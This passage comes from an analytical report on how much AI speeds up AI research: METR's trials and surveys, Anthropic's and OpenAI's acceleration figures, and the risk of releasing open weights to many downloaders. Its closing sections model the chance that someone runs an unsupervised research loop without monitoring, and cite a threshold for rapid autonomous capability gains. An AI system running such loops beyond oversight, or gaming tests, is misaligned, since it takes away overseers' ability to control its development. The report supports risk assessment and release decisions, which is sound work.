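High standards for code also help explain why AI looked better in benchmarks than in the trial. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), AI agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Their code often worked but wasn't ready to use, because of missing tests, poor formatting or low overall quality. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, counts a task as solved if the code passes its tests. In a March 2026 research note, METR reported that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

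Research code has to meet different standards from code in a mature project. A script for a single experiment needs little documentation, and perhaps nobody will read it again, so untidiness matters less. But an error that changes the result without stopping the program can lead researchers to pursue a bad idea for weeks. The uplift in research could therefore be higher or lower than in the trial.

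An open-weight model might help newcomers to AI more than it helps the company that made it, because the benefit may depend on how well people know the code they work on. Becker and colleagues say their trial results are compatible with substantial speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and they note that earlier studies tended to find larger gains for less experienced workers. Researchers at a leading AI company resemble the developers in the trial because they know their own training code very well. A company new to AI, or a state that has just bought a large cluster, has to work with code that other people wrote.

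### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Its 57 participants, ten of them from the original study, submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February, with separate estimates for returning and new developers. The last column of the table shows each estimate as an uplift.

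| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
| Ten of the original 16, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

Both of the newer intervals include zero effect. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than these estimates suggest, because developers had become less willing to work without it. Some refused to join a study in which they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One reported not submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks for which AI was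 forbidden. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

This kind of selection can greatly change the measured uplift. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight of them take 2 hours each without AI and 1.9 hours with it. The other two take 12 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it. All ten would take 40 hours without AI and 19.2 hours with it, an uplift of about 2.1. But the developer doesn't want to risk 24 hours of manual work, and submits only the eight short tasks. The trial then finds a time saving of 5%, or an uplift of 1.05. Randomizing the submitted tasks doesn't correct for this, because the two long tasks were never in the trial.

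The 2025 trial's averaging method also understates the hours saved if AI helps most with long tasks, even when no tasks are missing. The method compares proportional changes in time, so a 12-hour task counts about as much as a 2-hour one. Applied to all ten tasks in the example, it would give a saving of about 33%, although the developer's total hours fall by 52%.

METR points out that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which limits the bias. However, the missing developers include some of the most active users of AI. A group that downloads a model to build a better one will probably organise its work around AI, as these developers do, so the trial provides its weakest evidence about the people most relevant to a release decision.

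Agents also made working time harder to record, because developers often did something else while an agent was running. If a developer spends an hour supervising three agents on three different tasks, counting the full hour toward each task would triple the measured time.

In its progress report for that winter, METR called this type of trial "now unreliable" and considered several replacements. One is to assign each person to work with or without AI for the whole study, so that nobody can choose which tasks they might have to do without AI. But people who rely on AI would then be even less willing to join, and the study would need more participants to detect the same effect. METR also considered shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, as well as surveys, studies of agents' transcripts, and trials in which everyone does the same task. It has since tried a survey and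 a trial with a common task.

### Speed and value in self-reports

Saving time on a task is different from producing more value, because people change what they work on when some tasks become faster. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who works eight hours a day writing documents, which take one hour each, and pull requests, which take five. AI then cuts the time for a pull request to one hour. The engineer wants a balance of the two, so the value of a day's work is the square root of documents × pull requests. Both before and after AI arrives, the best plan is to spend half the day on each.

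Before AI, the engineer produces four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day. With AI, it is four of each. This gives three different measures of uplift:

- The old day's work took 8 hours and now takes 4.8, an uplift of 1.7.
- The new day's work takes 8 hours and would have taken 24 without AI, an uplift of 3.
- The value of a day's work rises from √3.2 to √16, an uplift of 2.2.

When people estimate how much longer their current work would have taken without AI, they are giving the second measure, which overstates the gain in value. The overstatement is largest when AI makes it quick to do things that were hardly worth doing before. METR's ordering of the three measures assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task, and the 2025 trial gives good reason to doubt this.

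Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how AI changed the value of their work, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. One version of that question also asked about other years, and the median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027.

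The answer for March 2025 is close to what the developers in the first trial believed at about the same time. They thought AI had reduced their time by 20%, an uplift of 1.25, but the measured uplift was 0.84, so their estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents made the same error in 2026, their true uplift in value was about 1.3, not 2. There is no particular reason to expect the error to stay the same as the tools improve, so this only roughly indicates how unreliable the answers could be.

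The sample is also a weak guide to technical workers in general, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They knew about the earlier trial, which could have made their answers more accurate or simply more cautious. METR also examined seven respondents who had reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

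METR still considers surveys useful because they are cheap and easy for a company to run on its own staff. It recommends asking about value instead of speed, and prioritizing managers or people who study productivity over the workers themselves. Anthropic's staff surveys, including the one that produced the fourfold figure mentioned earlier, also rely on respondents to estimate what would have happened without AI, which is difficult.

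### Evidence on research work

No published randomized trial appears to compare machine-learning researchers with and without AI over whole research projects. The closest is a pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November. All participants had to make a fine-tuning script run faster, a task like the RE-Bench problem described in the previous section. METR randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

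This design solves two of the problems with the earlier trials, because participants can't hold back the tasks that AI helps with most and don't have to work without AI. It also measures the difference between two models, which a developer needs to know to judge the marginal risk of a release.

The pilot covers one engineering task with a single clear measure of success, so it can't show whether the better model also helps people choose what to study. The speedup is also measured in active human time, which could be misleading as agents work more independently. Suppose a person spends ten minutes instructing an agent, and by morning it has matched what someone with an older model achieves in eight hours of work. That counts as a 48-fold speedup, even though the script is no faster than the other person's and the agent may have used a lot of computing power.

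A natural experiment provides contrary evidence. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written article, summarises a November paper by Yining Hua of Harvard. A US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 from 12 June 2026 until 1 July, so Claude Code users who had relied on it had to use an older model, usually Opus 4.8. The rate at which projects accepted their changes barely moved. Five model upgrades in 2026 also produced no reliable increase, whereas starting to use a coding agent at all made a much larger difference.

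The two results may be compatible. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so developers who lost Fable 5 probably gave up less than the difference METR measured. Someone also has to review each change before it is merged into a project, so writing code faster may only lengthen the review queue, whereas METR's participants didn't need anyone's approval to make the script faster. AI research includes both kinds of work, since some ideas have a quick, clear test and others have to wait for a senior researcher's judgement or for chips to become available.

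This disagreement matters for open release. If having some agent matters far more than having the best one, a slightly stronger open-weight model adds little to what people can already download. If the pilot's result also holds for open-weight models, one release could nearly double the speed of some research engineering. Total research output would grow less because of the limit on experiments. With fixed compute, 1.8 times the labour gives only about 1.3 times the output in the earlier production function, assuming equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of 0.5.

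Evidence from other fields shows what AI can do in research but doesn't measure uplift. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) used a language model to rerun the calculations behind 4,452 economics articles. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. In 496 articles it made a calculation more than ten times as fast without losing accuracy, and in 923 it added a new analysis that fitted the article's aims.

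Schwartz and colleagues did not compare people with and without the workflow, so their results don't show how much time it would save an economist. AI developers trying to rebuild a rival's published methods would usually have a harder task than the model did, because economists had already supplied a package of data and code, and AI companies often publish neither.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics using a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The messages suggest more limited use so far. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages, and scientists went back to clarify, check or revise the AI's output after about a third of their requests. The survey is weak evidence about how much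 faster research will become, because the participants had chosen to use ChatGPT and all three authors have ties to OpenAI.

### A trial before an open release

A developer could adapt METR's pilot to test a model before publishing its weights. One group of teams would use the best open-weight model already available, and the other would use the candidate. A group without AI would add little, because few good researchers would agree to join it and people can already download capable models. The candidate would have to run on servers controlled by the developer or a trusted evaluator, so that participants couldn't copy it.

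The teams should resemble the organisations that might use the released model to build a stronger one. Some could be experienced researchers from second-tier AI companies, and others good engineers who have never trained a large model. The trial would randomly assign whole teams to one of the two models and give every team the same project. Both models would need equally good tools, since poor tools could make the candidate look safer than it is.

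Each team would get a fixed number of chip-hours for running its experiments and its AI agents. If running agents didn't count against this budget, the trial would favour a model that needs thousands of copies to make progress, and most people who download the model couldn't afford to run that many. The developer could repeat the trial with a larger budget to see how the uplift changes for organisations with more chips.

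The main outcome should be research progress, not hours saved. For example, teams could have two weeks to find a better way of training a small model. The evaluator would then apply each team's method to a larger model and measure the improvement on tests the team had never seen. This would catch methods that work only at small scale or merely exploit the test.

The number of teams depends on how small an uplift the developer wants to detect. A standard approximation is:

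teams per group = 16 × σ² / (ln u)²

Here u is the uplift and σ is the spread in the logarithm of research progress between teams using the same model. With that many teams in each group, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of u. If σ is 0.5, a typical team's progress differs from the average by a factor of about 1.6. Detecting an uplift of 1.8 then takes about 12 teams in each group, and detecting an uplift of 1.25 takes about 80.

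A team of three people working 80 hours each at METR's original rate of $150 an hour would cost $36,000. Renting eight chips for the two weeks would add about $5,000 at the price used earlier. The smaller trial would therefore cost about $1 million and the larger one about $6.6 million, not including the cost of checking the methods at larger scale. Developers who spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford either. They may find the delay harder to accept if a rival is about to publish a similar model.

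A trial with 12 teams per group could easily miss an uplift of 1.25, so finding no clear difference would not show that the candidate is safe to release. The developer should decide before the trial how large an uplift would stop the release, and publish the full interval afterwards. Even a precise result would probably underestimate the eventual uplift, because downloaders will have much longer than the trial's two weeks.

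The trial would also benefit from a third group, in which agents run the candidate model with the same chips but no human help. If they make much less progress than the teams, the model still depends on skilled people, and organisations without them will gain less from the release. If they do about as well, a shortage of researchers is no longer much of an obstacle, and it would be more useful to test a longer research loop on more chips than to run another trial with people.

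## Measuring acceleration inside AI companies

AI companies can follow their whole research effort for months, while a randomized trial covers only a small part of the work that goes into a new model. Companies count the code that staff write, ask staff how much AI helps, record which tasks agents complete, and track how quickly new models improve. These figures measure different things, and a very large gain on tasks can accompany a modest gain in progress.

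### From faster tasks to faster progress

Suppose AI speeds up a share f of a researcher's work by a factor of k and leaves the rest unchanged. The same work then goes faster overall by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If half the work is coding and AI makes coding eight times as fast, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.5625 of the original time, so it gets done about 1.78 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the overall speed, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. For the whole job to go four times as fast, AI would have to make about 86% of the work eight times as fast.

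The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If they instead shift towards useful work that AI has made quicker, the gain in value is larger, as in METR's example of the engineer.

Making researchers faster doesn't speed up progress in capabilities by the same factor, because capabilities also depend on training compute. Anthropic's figures for 2018 to early 2024 imply that growth in compute supplied about 40% of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, and better methods about 60%. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve about 2.7 times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double (0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 ≈ 2).

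Researchers also need experiment compute to find better methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. Under this assumption, research output rises with the square root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, thinks the required multiple might be about ten after several months of fast progress, because the easier ideas have already been found. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

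### Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the research uplift this implies. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI speeds up only coding, that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, and that researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

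If they had kept the same mix of work, their code output could at most have doubled, along with everything else. An eightfold rise means they now write far more code for each hour of thinking, discussing or planning. In Kwa's simplest model, where the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, uplift is 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.83.

Other elasticities give nearly the same answer, as his results show:

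| Elasticity | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

Only an enormous speedup in coding can explain the extra code if code is a poor substitute for other work, because researchers then spend most of their time on the other work. A smaller speedup is enough if code is a good substitute, because they then spend most of their time coding. Kwa also tried a version in which AI helps less with the code that matters most, and got an uplift between 2.3 and 2.7. He concludes that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled researchers' output, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times.

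The estimate is much more sensitive to the value of the extra code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Kwa calculates an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1 if AI lengthens Anthropic's code by the same factor. His colleague Nate Rush objected that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. With that increase, Kwa's simplest formula gives an uplift of 1.6.

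One commenter thought that most of the new code was for products such as Claude Code, which bring in revenue but do little for research. Another, who writes software with agents, said that finding good product ideas had replaced coding as the main bottleneck. Researchers might also write more code because they enjoy working with agents, or because the company counts how much they write. Kwa accepts that all this is possible but thinks the effects would have to be very large to bring uplift below 2. That seems too confident, since Rush's modest corrections are enough to do so. Anthropic could narrow the range by having an AI strip useless lines from samples of old and new code, then comparing what remains.

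Even if Kwa is right, Anthropic's progress may not have doubled. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a model in which research output is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, multiplying labour by 2.83 while compute stays fixed raises research output 1.77-fold. If 40% of progress comes from more compute and 60% from better methods, capabilities then improve only about 1.5 times as fast. The fourfold productivity that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring would make capabilities improve about 1.7 times as fast.

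So Anthropic could report both the fourfold figure and, in April, a speedup "well short of" a doubling without contradicting itself. The fourfold figure is still hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about how it ran the survey.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on progress itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment beyond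 free use of Anthropic's models.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI, which includes models the company has not released. According to Globaia, an organisation that publishes charts of AI progress, scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR puts the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

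Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic may have been behind its rivals in 2025, in which case some of its later speed came from catching up and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or the rivals may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, in which case progress before October 2025 looks faster than it was and 1.4 is too low. METR's overall estimate of about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3, also draws on evidence it could not publish.

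A faster-rising index does not by itself show that AI is doing the research. On the public version of the index, Epoch AI found that progress had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, well before agents could do much research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and with more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, perhaps because developers had not trained for those conditions. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the recent doubling comes on top of the earlier speedup. But another new training method could produce a similar speedup, and METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks, where reinforcement learning improves performance most easily.

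Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR quotes the company's explanation that this information "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind them.

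### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. AI contributes mostly by helping researchers. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

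Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, a sensible company buys more compute to test them. In Greenblatt's model, when labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in that ratio attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to extra research compute, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but apparently not faster growth in research compute. One researcher METR interviewed said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

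The argument assumes that the price per chip stays the same as a company buys more compute. If each doubling of research compute made further compute about 2.5 times as expensive, Anthropic would have bought much less, and AI's share would be 80% after all. Tadepalli thinks such a steep rise is unlikely.

METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic had no use for the extra chips until AI could write the experiments, it is reasonable to say that AI caused the whole gain. But an outsider with a fixed number of chips would get only the part that comes from labour. If progress has doubled and 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is also the AI Futures Project's estimate as reported by Globaia. At 44%, AI alone makes it about 1.4 times as fast.

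It is also unclear whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz writes that a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model could explain the data from released models alone, but that data from internal models rule this out. Globaia cites an analysis that finds the data equally consistent with a lasting shift to a faster, steady pace and with a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not see any bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's analysis of the bottlenecks is redacted.

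### Anthropic's risk reports and its threshold

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but mainly because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a key field. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. The report's staff survey was small, offered too few answer options, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility of AI substantially accelerating research before fully automating it, the possibility that matters most for open release.

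By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests no longer separated stronger models from weaker ones, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence. Its public report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less definite. The central estimate in that version was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

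Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones. Cotra had already concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The published data can't confirm whether it had, because an estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is consistent with either conclusion.

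A forecast is a reasonable basis for such a decision. METR needed about a year of models to make even this rough estimate of the new pace. A company that waited for proof of a sustained doubling would have trained several more models by then. Developers deciding whether to publish weights have even more reason to act on forecasts, since they can't withdraw a published model if later evidence shows they should.

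### OpenAI's figures by type of work

OpenAI publishes a more direct measure of what its agents can do. In September 2026 it said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which it published on 18 November, estimates that in October its agents completed unaided 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

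The time saved by delegating a task depends partly on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person has to do the whole task if the attempt fails. At the March success rate of 23%, the average task takes 2.8 hours, a speedup of only 1.07 times. Doubling the success rate to 46% raises the speedup to about 1.4 times, and at 79% it is about 2.7 times.

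These rates apply only to tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Researchers probably kept many of the tasks they expected agents to fail at, so 46% overstates the share of all such tasks that agents could complete. The figure also leaves out cases where a person and an agent do well together.

### What an outsider gets from the same weights

Leading companies spend heavily on running models for their own researchers. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. An outsider running its own copies might pay less, but a team of 100 working the same way would still need tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing power a year. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its main internal platform in August, according to Globaia. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that the companies run their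 models with something like 10,000 times the compute that ordinary users have.

Experiments also need more chips. Suppose an AI model makes researchers four times as productive at both a leading company and an outside developer. In Greenblatt's model, the company raises its research output fourfold if it also quadruples its research compute. The developer, with the same chips as before, raises its output only 2.1-fold, from a much lower starting point.

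Open-weight models also lag behind the models covered in the companies' own reports. According to Kwa, Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when staff probably had Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 5.8 times in early 2026, when they had Mythos Preview. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scores close to the newer Opus 4.8 on PostTrainBench, so the late-2025 figure may be a fair guide to today's open-weight models. Kwa's simplest formula converts that figure to an uplift of 1.6, which raises research output about 1.3-fold if compute is fixed. For an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview, the same steps give an uplift of 2.4 and a 1.6-fold rise in output. Padded code would make these estimates too high, and help with work other than coding would make them too low.

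Anthropic's private methods and data probably matter too, though nobody outside the company can say how much. If its reason for the redactions is sound, information that does not come with the weights would help other developers move faster. Some of the acceleration that seems to come from the model may therefore come from Anthropic's training code, practice environments and years of recorded experiments that its agents can search.

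Experienced staff make the decisions that agents still handle badly. According to Globaia, Epoch AI divided the work of frontier researchers and engineers into 62 tasks and rated how much of each task AI typically does. AI leads in writing code, generating training data and launching runs. People still choose what to work on, allocate compute and decide what to release.

The company figures therefore probably overstate what most downloaders would gain. But they could understate the gain for an organisation with plenty of chips and few engineers, because Anthropic and OpenAI had excellent engineers before AI could help them.

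### Isolating the model's contribution

AI companies usually adopt a new model at the same time as better tools, more chips and new training methods, so a graph of progress can't separate their effects. METR's assessment recorded when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which helps, but a company could learn more by randomly choosing which research teams get the new model first. The others would keep the old one for, say, two months, and every team would have the same chips for both agents and experiments. The difference in research progress would then come mainly from the model.

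The company could also give half the teams in each group twice as many chips. Suppose the new model alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3, extra chips alone do the same, and the two together double it. An outsider with the model but no new chips should expect a factor of 1.3, so a report that gave only the doubling would badly mislead them.

A release decision would require comparing the candidate with the best existing open-weight model, as in the trial proposed in the previous section. Teams would also have to use published methods and ordinary tools instead of the company's own.

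That trial would last two weeks, while a staggered rollout inside a company could run for months and include the choice of research problems, which short trials mostly leave out. The rollout's main weakness is that colleagues share code and results. Teams without the new model would benefit from what other teams discovered with it, so the measured effect would be too small.

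## Many actors running research loops

The figures from AI companies show what one organisation does with a model. An open release gives the model to thousands of people and organisations, and each decides independently what to do with it. According to the fourth premise of the claim, one of them may be enough to build something dangerous.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can alone take an action that affects everyone. All the members want the common good, but each can only roughly estimate whether the action would do more good than harm. The most optimistic member decides whether it happens, so the group acts more often than it should. In one of the paper's examples, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works in the late 1970s,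 and all four kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine believed that this secrecy fuelled the Cold War, so they pieced together the mechanism and published it.

Suppose the act has a true value V, which is negative if the act is harmful. Each of N actors sees V plus a random error, and acts if the result is above zero. Let p be the chance that one actor's error makes a harmful act look good. If the errors are independent, all N actors hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one acts is therefore:

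P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For example, let V be −1 and let the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An actor mistakenly acts when its error is above 1, so p is about 16%. The chance that at least one acts is 29% with two actors, 58% with five and 97% with 20, even though nobody is selfish and the estimates are right on average.

### From a few publishers to thousands of downloaders

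The model applies first to developers deciding whether to publish a research-capable AI model. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight over three years. If all eight could publish such a model, and publishing it had a value of −1, the chance that at least one would do so would be 75%. The real number is lower, because companies such as Anthropic keep their weights private as a matter of policy. However, a developer that decides against publishing can reconsider a month later, and could mistakenly decide to publish each time it does.

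Each downloader then decides whether to run a research loop without safeguards such as monitoring the agents or testing the models they produce. Far more people make this second decision. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a program in which an AI agent runs machine-learning experiments in a loop. OSS Insight counted 7,594 copies of the project, which had attracted 54,000 bookmarks in 19 days. Fortune (2026) reported that Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, left it running overnight on company data, and that it ran 37 experiments and improved his model's performance by 19%. VentureBeat reported that on another night, 35 agents on a shared network ran 333 experiments without supervision. These loops were small, and some people who copied the program may never have run it, but people clearly need little encouragement to start a research loop.

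Suppose an unsafe loop is a very bad idea, with a true value of −3. Each actor then has only about a 0.13% chance of misjudging it. If five developers keep the model to themselves, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 0.7%. With 500 downloaders it is 49%, and with 5,000 it is 99.9%. A release can therefore make it almost certain that somebody will misjudge the loop, even if a few organisations would almost certainly have judged it correctly, so the publisher has to plan for the least cautious downloader, however sensible the typical one is.

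Anyone who uses a released model to build a stronger one then has to decide whether to publish it, so each release can also increase the number of future publishers.

### When actors make the same mistakes

Actors who read the same research, or ask the same AI model for advice, will tend to make similar errors. Even different AI models often go wrong together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

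effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation. Nine models gave about 2.2 effective votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Better models may not solve the problem, since both *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

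Putting Kohli's effective number into the formula for the curse understates the chance that somebody acts. The effective number describes how much a group gains by averaging its opinions, while the curse depends on the single most favourable opinion. Even when actors share much of their error, the rest varies from one actor to another, and in a large group somebody's will be extreme. With a correlation of 0.4, 20 actors count as 2.3, which lowers the calculated chance from 97% to 33%. The table compares this shortcut with a direct calculation for V = −1, where every pair of actors has errors with a correlation of 0.4.

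| Number of actors | Independent errors | Correlated errors, effective-number shortcut | Correlated errors, direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 28% | 45% |
| 20 | 97% | 33% | 72% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 35% | 99% |

Shared errors therefore matter when a few developers decide whether to publish, but hardly at all when a thousand downloaders decide what to do next. The value of 0.4 is only illustrative, because Kohli's models were judging sentences, not the risks of AI research.

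Correlation also leaves the average number of mistaken actors unchanged, at 3.2 out of 20. Correlated errors make it more likely both that nobody acts and that many act at once.

### Hostile actors and actors without chips

Everyone in the basic model means well, but some downloaders won't, and better estimates won't stop someone who wants to cause harm or doesn't care. If one downloader in a thousand would run an unsafe loop whatever the evidence, a group of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one. Probably none of the few companies able to publish a leading model would do this, so a release also changes the kind of people who decide whether to run an unsafe loop.

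A shortage of chips has the opposite effect. Most downloaders don't have enough chips to build a generally stronger model, so they don't count towards N when the danger is that someone will build one. If only five out of 1,000 have enough, the chance in the original example drops from near certainty back to 58%, and if only two do, it drops to 29%.

The most extreme danger could require only a very small group of people. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* describes a threshold at which AI agents could rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities, for instance within a year, with "little compute" and help from a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. But it defines "little compute" as less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training, so a model could meet the threshold and still need more chips than nearly any downloader has.

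The effect of extra actors also depends on how the harm arises. If it comes from the strongest model that anyone builds, extra actors of similar ability add fairly little. If results are normally distributed, the best of 20 is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. If hardware is very unequal, the actor with the most chips will usually get the best result. But if the harm adds up across actors, as with thousands of people fine-tuning models for fraud, even small research loops add to it.

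The fourth premise is therefore strongest for small, specialised improvements, where N could be in the thousands. For a generally stronger model, N is probably a few dozen at most, mainly companies and states. That is still enough for the curse to matter, but governments can identify most of these actors.

### Remedies before and after release

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity: people acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting. One way to do this is to share evidence and reasoning. A few developers could compare their test results before any of them publishes. However, well-informed people can still disagree, and some of the evidence may be dangerous to share. After a release, the publisher can warn downloaders, but it doesn't know who most of them are or what they have found.

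Actors can also set a higher threshold for acting without consulting each other. Each assumes that its estimate is the most favourable in the group and asks whether it would still act. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the act is as likely to be good as bad. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate of the act's value is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. If the true value is −1, the higher threshold reduces the chance that at least one of four agents mistakenly acts from 50% to 9%. If the true value is +1, the chance that at least one acts is still 94%.

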